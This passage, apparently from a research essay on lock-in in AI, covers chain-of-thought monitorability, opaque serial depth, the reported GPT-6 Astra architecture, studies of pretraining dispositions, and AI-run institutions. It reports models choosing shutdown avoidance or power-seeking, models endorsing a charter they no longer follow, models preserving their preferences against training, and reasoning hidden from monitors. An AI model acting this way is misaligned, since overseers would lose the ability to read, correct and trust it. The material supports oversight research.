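To weigh that loss, developers need a way to compare architectures. Counting layers gives a rough comparison, but engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah proposed a more exact measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

The depth of a computation is the number of simple operations that must happen one after another, where each operation takes at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 9. The first layer multiplies and then applies a simple function (2 steps), the second multiplies, adds four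 numbers and applies the function (4 steps), and the output multiplies and adds four numbers (3 steps).

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can interpret, such as the prompt, each token of the chain of thought, and the answer. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between one interpretable point and the next. Since many circuits can compute the same result, the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Nobody has a practical way to find that circuit, so published figures are upper limits. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 (27 billion parameters).

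The measure depends heavily on which points people count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this partly to judgement. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter rule in September. Under the version that Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set out, a point counts only if all of the following hold:

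- In pretraining, the model learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as prose, code or images.
- Developers have not added outputs without a human meaning, such as invented tokens or blends of several words.
- Developers have not retrained the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

Anyone who knows the planned architecture and training recipe can apply this rule before training begins, when changing the plan is easiest. But the rule does not capture some losses of readability. A chain of thought that degenerates into gibberish during ordinary training still counts as text. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want to detect changes of architecture, and they recommend measuring readability separately.

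For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

rounding each logarithm up. L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 100 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100 to this, and doubling the numbers per token adds 400. Doubling the layers adds another 8,600. Developers have mostly made models more capable in ways that add little depth, and Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

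Suppose three developers each run this stack of layers 1,000 times on a problem. The first has the model write a token after every pass, as today's models do. The second loops the stack ten times before each token. The third feeds the model's internal state straight back to the bottom of the stack after every pass and has the model write text only at the end.

| Design | Steps in the whole chain | Longest run of steps without text |
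|---|---|---|
| A token after every pass | 8.6 million | 8,600 |
| A token after every ten passes | 8.6 million | 86,000 |
| Internal state fed back 1,000 times | 8.6 million | 8.6 million |

All three models can reason for equally long. The one that writes after every pass leaves 1,000 tokens for an overseer to read, while the one that feeds back its internal state leaves none until its answer. Printing some text along the way would not lower that model's opaque serial depth, because the long chain of unread steps would remain. An overseer would see what looked like a chain of thought without knowing how much of the reasoning had happened outside it.

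The same numbers help explain why developers are tempted. A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. The internal state in this example has 8,192 numbers, and at 16 bits each, it can hold more than 7,000 times as much. A model might not use all that capacity well, but converting its working into words still discards a lot of information.

Opaque serial depth is useful for spotting changes this large, but it is much less reliable for small ones. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the unusually high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, to a flaw in their own definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, probably have lower depth than others. But later upper limits for Gemma 4 were higher for the mixture-of-experts version (21,235) than for an ordinary version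 with more parameters (13,750). Depth also measures how much unread reasoning a structure allows, which may be far more than a particular model has learned to do.

### What experiments have found

Researchers can also directly test what models can do without written reasoning. In *Think Fast* (June 2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues estimated that the length of task frontier models can complete without a chain of thought doubles about every 373 days. Watts and Sokol write in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) that this ability had for years grown at about half the rate of ability with written reasoning. A widening gap is good for oversight, because it means that models increasingly need to write out their reasoning to do the hardest tasks they can. Watts and Sokol add that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to have broken the pattern, with a very large increase in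 what it can do without written reasoning.

DiffusionGemma shows how much depends on the details of a new architecture. Between one revision of its text and the next, the model passes along both the draft words and a set of internal numbers. Its opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if people can interpret what it passes along, and 28.6 times if they can't. The higher figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions, but the model usually makes 12 to 16, which would cut the figure by about two-thirds.

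To find out which is closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues restricted the internal numbers to representing only a few likely words at each position. With the eight most likely words, the model did as well on their benchmarks as it did unrestricted. These words were usually guesses at the final text at that position or nearby, which suggests that the numbers contained little hidden reasoning. In separate tests, DiffusionGemma's chain of thought was about as informative to monitors as Gemma 4's.

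This is good evidence that abandoning the usual word-by-word design doesn't have to make a model unreadable. But DiffusionGemma has a component that pushes its internal numbers towards the ones it uses for actual words. Engels and colleagues also warn that models with different designs or much more reward-based training could be far more opaque. Sheffield and colleagues are less optimistic. They count the model's internal numbers as unreadable and expect techniques for interpreting them to work less well as models grow.

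The results for looped models are also mixed. Wang and colleagues tested the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, with four, six and eight loops. In their most demanding tests, extra loops made the chain of thought less informative on some tasks and made little difference on others. They found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. But these models are far smaller than frontier models, and the comparison includes models trained in different ways, so it is weak evidence about a large looped model that a company has trained heavily to reason.

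### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The question became urgent on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, a technique in which a model reuses its layers. The technique can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, which matters to businesses that complain about the cost of the best models (Fortune, 2026). It also means part of the model's reasoning never appears in ordinary language. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

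OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that had asked developers to report such changes. In his reply, which appears in the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

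If that is accurate, Astra is nothing like the example model that feeds its state back 1,000 times. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the more relevant comparison is with the models that Astra replaced. Open models have barely become deeper since GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If they were two-thirds as deep, for example, a model with twice GPT-4's depth would be three times as deep as its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even a doubling equals years of growth at the usual pace. Outsiders can't check Pachocki's statement because OpenAI has not published the necessary details of the architecture.

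Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, doubts that the reported architecture would explain much. He argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. A model with more passes may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but so would a larger model. He also thinks the journalist may have misunderstood the technique or been describing a different one.

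The loss of readability is undisputed, whatever its cause. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra, which Davies and Bearman quote, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and many more tasks that the model can do without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's past models, although its reasoning remained legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

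The cause matters for what to do next. If Astra's structure is responsible, developers could recover readable reasoning by returning to the older design. If Astra writes less because it is more capable, keeping the transformer as it is would only delay the problem. Both explanations could be true, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell them apart. Davies and Bearman say that no frontier model has been confirmed to use latent reasoning architectures, and that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports of a looped design. A looped model that still writes a chain of thought would in any case fall between today's usual design and full latent reasoning.

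### What developers could disclose

Outsiders learned about Astra's possible architecture from a news report two days before OpenAI began releasing the model. This matters for the first premise because outsiders can't influence a choice they don't know about, even though it may still be open to a few companies.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models near the frontier, including internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would not have to show anyone the architecture. An outside evaluator could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false claims. Redwood Research also wants companies to share their evidence about how readable different designs are, let outside experts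 run their own experiments, and publish a policy on how they trade performance against readability.

To check whether monitoring still works in practice, Davies and Bearman want companies to give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture. They also want companies to publish four measures: how easily a person can follow the reasoning, how well it matches what the model actually did, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as watching the model's actions. Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that no company disclosed everything on the list, but each item had been disclosed by at least one of them. Full disclosure therefore looks feasible, though the companies currently use different methods, so their results are hard to compare.

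Disclosure might also help with a coordination problem. A company may be willing to give up some performance to keep its models readable, but only if it knows its competitors are doing the same. But publicity alone may not do much. OpenAI disclosed Astra's loss of readability, drew heavy criticism, and released the model anyway.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found, had already proposed a norm for choosing between architectures. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability research can provide similar insight into models. The recommendation usefully includes a condition for ending it, so it would not bind developers to the transformer forever. But "all else equal" rarely holds when a new design is cheaper to run,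 and the Forum says that other considerations may override its advice.

### The case against freezing the design

The most obvious drawback of a firm commitment to readable transformers would be lost performance. If latent reasoning turns out to be much more efficient, a company that refuses to use it will charge more for weaker models, and customers may move to a competitor that uses it. The world would then lose the benefit of readable reasoning anyway. A freeze would therefore need most leading developers to take part, and some way to check that they were complying.

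A freeze might also protect something less valuable than it appears, because a chain of thought is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues warn that it can look harmless while the reasoning that matters happens inside the network, and that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning. A developer who treats a harmless-looking chain of thought as proof of safety could be worse off than one who has no chain of thought to read and takes other precautions.

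Chains of thought can omit some of a model's reasoning. This is a strong objection to relying on them alone, but a weaker one to preserving them. A monitor doesn't have to catch everything to be worth running, and an incomplete record can still reveal a plan to cheat. The omissions matter more as models improve. If models can do more within a single pass, fewer dangerous tasks will require them to write anything, even if nobody changes the architecture.

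Watts and Sokol conclude that developers should build in another way to see what a model is doing. In their proposed design, dangerous abilities such as virology or hacking would sit in separate modules, and a monitor would watch which modules the model used. Heavy use of the virology module together with parts that specialise in deception or long-term planning would trigger extra checks. An overseer would learn much less from this than from a readable chain of thought, but the monitor might still work after chains of thought stopped being informative. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that abilities might leak between modules and that separating them might make the model less capable.

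A strict commitment could also rule out better methods. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that training a model's reasoning directly could make the model substantially safer, even if the reasoning became a less faithful record of its thinking. And a rule against every architecture with high opaque serial depth could have excluded DiffusionGemma, which turned out to be about as easy to monitor as the model it was based on. On the third premise, researchers have identified a valuable property of today's models, but they don't know enough to say that the transformer is the only design that can have it, or how long it will last.

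### When inertia protects oversight

Inertia made it harder to switch from existing reactors and internet addresses to something that might have been better, but it also helps to preserve the transformer's readable reasoning, a safety benefit that nobody planned. Lock-in can therefore be useful, and someone who values readable reasoning may hope that the second premise is true, at least for a while.

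Inertia protects the current design more against some alternatives than others. Full latent reasoning gives up much of what made the transformer well suited to its chips. If each step of training needs the internal state from the step before, the model can no longer process a whole text at once. Looping, which runs each group of layers several times, is a much smaller change. The model keeps the same kind of layers and can still process all the words of a training text together, so developers can adopt looping without giving up most of their investment in hardware and software.

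Small changes could also add up. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of replacing a 120-layer model with 60 layers that run twice. The depth stays about the same, so at first an overseer loses almost nothing. But the developer can later raise the number of loops to four or eight without adding parameters, and readable reasoning may be lost without anyone ever deciding to give it up.

A company that had switched to an unreadable architecture could still go back to training ordinary transformers, but it would have to offer customers a slower or weaker model than the one they were used to. This commercial obstacle would be a form of path dependence, and it would come closer to lock-in as more products came to rely on the new design. Redwood Research wants disclosure to cover internal prototypes because a company can drop an unreadable architecture much more easily early in research than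 after scaling it up.

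## Dispositions set in pretraining

Readable reasoning depends partly on language habits that a model picks up in pretraining. Other dispositions, or tendencies to act in a certain way across many situations, may form there too. If later training can't shift them, developers have to get pretraining right. Researchers can test this version of the second premise directly, which nobody can do with reactors or internet addresses. They train copies of a model that differ only in their early training data, give every copy the same later training, and check whether the copies still behave differently.

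### Text about AI in the training data

Pretraining text contains a great deal about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on such text behaves like the AI systems described in it. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the four, about 1% of those tokens came from synthetic documents in which an AI system faced a high-stakes decision and chose either well or badly.

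Each model then answered 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. The misaligned action was the one that would help an AI system avoid shutdown, gain resources or otherwise pursue its own goals. About a third of the questions came from sources that the synthetic documents did not cover.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
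|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which included more than two million example conversations. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. The benefit of that text therefore lasted through post-training. The harm from text about badly behaved AI did not last, and the model exposed to it ended up less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour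 easier for post-training to target.

The post-training was a weak test of whether dispositions from pretraining persist, though. Its safety examples mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests, while the questions tested deception and power-seeking. It also left out the heavy reward-based training that leading companies now use. Each variant was trained only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from working for hours as an AI agent.

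### How early is early enough?

A disposition can survive post-training even if it is introduced late in pretraining. Tice and colleagues also tested a model that saw documents about well-behaved AI only in the final 1% of the base model's training. This model saw about a tenth as many of these documents as the model that read them throughout. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. A developer with a finished base model could therefore get most of the benefit without retraining it from scratch.

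In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for starting early. They took about 10% of the pretraining documents and added short first-person comments in which an assistant evaluated the text using a written set of values. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on these comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, while another was trained on the same comments only in the last stage.

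After the same post-training, the early model chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late one. It also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the written values. In a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, those gaps were about 4 and 7 points. The advantage of starting early may grow with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are far smaller than leading companies' models.

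The early start did not help with everything. The late model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The gains on moral dilemmas also appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the style and values of the pretraining comments. Minder and colleagues then trained the models further on chemistry material, which weakened every model's values, though the early models kept their lead. Mixing in one original safety example for every 20 chemistry examples restored most of what was lost.

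A third experiment found that the start of pretraining was often not the best time to introduce safety material. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material, such as refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text, from the beginning, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. Until then, they trained the models only on safe text. With ordinary text generation, the models that got the material after 20% or 60% were the least likely to comply with harmful requests. Starting at the beginning worked best with a generation method that discards continuations the model itself marks as probably harmful.

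Models that started on safety material later also saw less of it in total, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of timing. But doing better with less material makes their results harder to dismiss.

These experiments used different material and measured different things, so their findings may all be correct. Adding material late seems to be enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to make simple choices between good and bad conduct. The best evidence that values have to come early concerns how a model applies them to unfamiliar dilemmas, and it comes from one research group. Even the late additions in these studies came before post-training, when companies usually do most of their work on behaviour.

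### Leaving knowledge out

The clearest example of an early choice that resists later change is which knowledge to leave out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to dangerous biology before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The more elaborate filter, which used a second model to check flagged documents, took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data.

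O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with safeguards that are added to a finished model to disrupt its processing of dangerous topics. The two approaches initially worked about equally well, but filtering was harder to undo with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier researchers had undone added safeguards within several hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles quickly weakened the added safeguards, but it did not affect the filtered models.

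A safeguard added after pretraining probably hides knowledge that is still in the weights, so a little training can bring it back. A model trained on filtered data never learned the material, so someone has to teach it from the beginning. But filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a person puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such information. Most of their measurements came from question-and-answer tests, which are only a rough guide to what a model could help someone do.

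The result also doesn't fully apply to dispositions. When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%, but adding examples of good behaviour brought them down to 9%. Removing examples of misbehaviour limits a model less than removing relevant facts does, because a model can still misbehave without having seen such examples.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

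Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, looked for a general reason why later training is fragile. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and saved each at three points along the way. They then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones, and vice versa. Returning a model to an earlier version's behavior was easier in all 27 comparisons, by margins ranging from almost nothing to about 30%.

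In a second test, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe behaviour and then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe behaviour. Models trained on more examples of safe behaviour lost their safety faster at first, then levelled off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity, because the model behaves like a stretched spring that returns towards its original length.

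Their theory gives a simple rule for how much a small disturbance affects what a model has learned from different sets of data. Roughly,

N₁ × Δ₁ = N₂ × Δ₂,

where N₁ is the amount of pretraining data, N₂ is the amount of alignment data, and each Δ is how much worse the model now fits that data. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data, the same disturbance damages the model's fit to the alignment data 1,000 times as much.

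The rule depends on the size of each dataset but not on the order in which the model saw them. It treats all the data as one collection for the model to compress. If the rule is right, pretraining has a lasting influence because it is so large, and coming first gives it no advantage. Developers could then shift the balance by using more data in post-training. Minder and colleagues note that some companies already spend about as much computing power on reward-based training as on pretraining, although computing power is not a direct measure of the amount of data.

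The theory also depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and Ji and colleagues did not test it over a full cycle of pretraining and alignment. A later experiment, run once on a larger model with 32 billion parameters, fits their general picture. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. One had only the usual alignment training, while the other was first trained on documents about the intended behaviour. Further harmless training eroded the behaviour in both, but more slowly in the second.

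Researchers have also found that a model may act to preserve its existing preferences during training. Tice and colleagues cite this as a reason to instill good dispositions before post-training begins.

### When later training wins

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence on the other side in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models of up to about 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns ships to trade routes. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers that follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers that maximise profit. They did this during midtraining, the stage between ordinary pretraining and post-training.

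All the models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When Baines and colleagues later gave them cases where the two conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit. What the model had read determined how it interpreted ambiguous examples, as advocates of early training would hope.

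But Baines and colleagues easily destroyed the effect by replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. The conflicting examples came to fewer than 100,000 tokens, so a few examples of the exact task can outweigh a very large amount of general description.

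The model could still recite the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. A developer who checked its values by talking to it would have concluded that the earlier training had survived. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fix a model's dispositions early and rely on them later, because the model may keep describing the same values after its behaviour has changed.

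Reading about the charter also only partly instilled the rules that post-training had not demonstrated. The models learned five of the seven rules from examples, and Baines and colleagues tested them on the other two. The reading raised the largest model's compliance with those two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. In a separate test, reward-based training reduced the effect of the reading even when none of the training cases favoured profit over the charter.

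These results concern documents added after ordinary pretraining, so they don't refute Minder and colleagues' claim that values last better when a model learns them from the start. Nobody has yet run the same stress test on a model trained that way. Baines and colleagues tested public methods, and they also caution that companies may use better ones.

Evidence from ordinary models also suggests that post-training changes a great deal. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with human participants in psychological experiments. Base models have come closer to human behaviour with each generation, but post-training moves them away from it, and the gap has widened in newer generations. These results don't measure safety, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining settles behaviour and post-training changes it only superficially.

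### Traits that pass between models

A disposition could outlast the model that first had it by passing to another model through training data. Developers often train one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), a practice called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

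*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. After this training, the student was more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared in several OpenAI models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, but Cloud and colleagues did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

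They also had a mathematical explanation for why a shared starting point would matter. In simplified form, suppose the student has weights *w* and the teacher has weights *w* + *d*, where *d* is the small change that came with the trait. For small changes, the two models' outputs differ by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how much each output moves when each weight moves. If the student learns to copy the teacher by reducing the squared difference between their outputs, its first step changes its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

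*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. So the first step can't take the student away from the teacher's change, and usually takes it closer, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different and the guarantee disappears.

Later work has confirmed the effect but found it uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and essentially none in Mistral's Ministral. Nief and colleagues found that the effect often depended on using the same background instructions in training and testing. In one setting, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched and 13% when the test omitted them.

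Nief and colleagues also concluded that the effect came from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. Their reason was that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, they got the effect while training all the weights of Pythia, a small model with 160 million parameters.

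More importantly for inheritance between generations, Tang and colleagues found that a shared starting point helps a lot but is not essential. They trained many student models on number lists and counted how many came to favour the teacher's preferred animal more than every comparison model did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison model | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
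| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can transfer between unrelated models through number lists, but the effect is usually weak and may be absent in larger models or for other traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student model with the same base as its teacher got better at counting letters by training on the teacher's answers to general instructions, while a student of about 30 billion parameters from a different family did not. One possible explanation is that the signal relies on internal features specific to each model, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports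 with tests on ten traits.

A different method of distillation weakens that reassurance. A developer can have the student write text and then train it on the probabilities the teacher would have given to every possible next token, which carry far more information than finished text. Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for bears this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, the largest of which had 6.9 billion parameters. Transfer did not consistently work better when the teacher and student were the same model. Developers increasingly use this kind of distillation in post-training. But a harmless preference for an animal is much simpler than a disposition to deceive, and these experiments do not establish that such a disposition would spread as easily.

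### What a new pretraining run reopens

A model's resistance to later training lies in its own weights. A new pretraining run starts from random weights, so the old model's dispositions are lost unless something else brings them back. A company can therefore revisit its choice of dispositions on its own, whereas no single owner could revisit the design of internet addresses.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because companies seldom disclose whether a new release comes from a fresh pretraining run or from more training of an existing base. Expense also limits how often companies can pretrain from scratch. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s for one pretraining run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and a leading company's run takes vastly more. Several releases may therefore share one base and whatever dispositions it acquired. The second premise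 has some force for such releases, and their shared weights also make subliminal transfer more likely.

Data is the main link between separate pretraining runs. Some of the research on choosing a model's values early used older models to supply those values. A Qwen model wrote the comments that Minder and colleagues used. Tice and colleagues generated about 15 million documents with six models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Nothing suggests that these models passed on anything harmful, but a developer who starts with fresh weights can still train an older model's judgements into them. People also publish text about how today's AI systems behave, and the next generation will be trained on it.

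This gives some support to Jedlička's idea that early choices leave traces in later systems. So far it is evidence of path dependence, not lock-in, because a developer who knows about an inherited trait can filter the data, write new examples or use a different teacher. The greater danger is that nobody will look for such traits, particularly if companies come to rely on AI systems to design their successors' training. Whether a whole society could lock in its values depends more on who controls the next training run than on any one model's weights.

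A new training run also doesn't change the copies people already have. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep and modify them, and the developer can't recall them when a safer version is ready. Developers therefore have to decide what such a model should never learn before they release it.

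## Institutions run by AI that could keep their first design

Being able to start again with a new pretraining run helps little if whoever controls future runs is determined never to do so. In the most extreme form of the second premise, an institution relies on AI to enforce its founding rules and never has to give them up.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues in detail that people could build such an institution. Suppose a coalition with most of the world's military and economic power agrees on a constitution and wants it to last forever. Written constitutions have not managed this, because later judges, soldiers and officials reinterpret or ignore them. Finnveden and colleagues think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could solve this problem. The coalition would preserve a detailed statement of its goals, have AI systems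 interpret and carry it out, and stop anyone from disrupting those systems.

By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They don't assume superintelligence, and they accept that such an institution might not be feasible until some time after AGI arrives. Most importantly, they argue only that it is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They also don't claim that the long-run future depends heavily on what people do today. It might not, if hardly anyone would want an institution that its own founders couldn't change, or if most people would come to similar moral views after enough thought.

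### Copying a goal without losing it

Writing preserves only part of what its authors thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, an institution's founders could store a whole mind, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed the institution's constitution with them at length. Later generations could then ask it what the founders would have wanted.

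The stored data would have to survive random hardware faults. In an online comment about the paper, Finnveden used an error rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day for ordinary computer memory. At that rate, if the stored mind fills a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits), faults would flip about 120,000 bits every day.

Now suppose the institution keeps several copies, compares them once a day and corrects any bit that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, it loses a bit only if the same bit flips in two of them on the same day. If *p* is the daily error rate, the chance of this is about 3*p*². With five copies, the same bit has to flip in three of them on the same day, and the chance is about 10*p*³.

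| Copies | Chance of losing a given bit in a day | Expected errors in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 6.8 × 10⁻²² | 2 million |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻³² | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With five copies, the chance of losing even one bit in a billion years is about 1 in 10,000. More sophisticated codes are similarly reliable and need less storage. The institution would still have to replace aging hardware.

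The calculation assumes that faults are independent, which is reasonable for stray bit flips but not for earthquakes or wars. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread the copies across the Earth and eventually into space. If each of ten sites independently had a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and the institution rebuilt lost sites within the year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 10⁻²⁰. But if there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that destroys every site at once, the institution has only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years, however many sites it has. A hack could be such an event, since identical copies may all have the same software weakness.

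### Applying old goals to new cases

Even a perfect copy has to deal with situations the founders never considered. Suppose the constitution guarantees free elections, and 10,000 years later people can make digital copies of themselves. Someone has to decide whether each copy gets a vote. The institution could load the stored mind in its original state, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. The mind would not have drifted, because it would not have been running.

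However, the explanation could distort the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest loading many copies, giving each a different summary of the evidence and having them discuss the answer. If the ruling depends on the order in which the copies heard the arguments, something has gone wrong. Another warning sign is when a less-informed copy hears a fair summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and concludes that the better-informed copy has broken a rule that should never be broken. Majority votes can remove random mistakes, but not mistakes caused by a misleading account that every copy received.

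The AI systems that do the institution's daily work would need to learn and adapt, so they might drift. The institution could reset them often, have other AI systems supervise them, and test them in simulated crises. A system might still pass every test and misbehave only when it received an input the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise systems more closely whenever an unprecedented input appeared, and would use tools for reading a system's internal computations. Asking a system about its values would not be enough, since the AI dispatchers in the shipping experiment kept endorsing a charter they no longer followed.

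An institution that feared drift enough could avoid difficult cases. It could ban ideas that destabilised its AI systems, or even stop technological and social change so that no new cases arose. Such measures would make permanence easier to achieve but much less attractive. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could choose to stagnate.

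Finnveden and colleagues regard this step as less certain than the other two. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen goal. They expect AI systems with the wrong goals to end up in control if people keep building more capable systems without ever learning how.

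### Keeping rivals and rebels out

Most regimes have depended on people who could turn against them. A coup succeeds when soldiers join it or refuse to stop it. AI soldiers and officials that shared the institution's goals would not defect, and the institution could make as many as it could afford.

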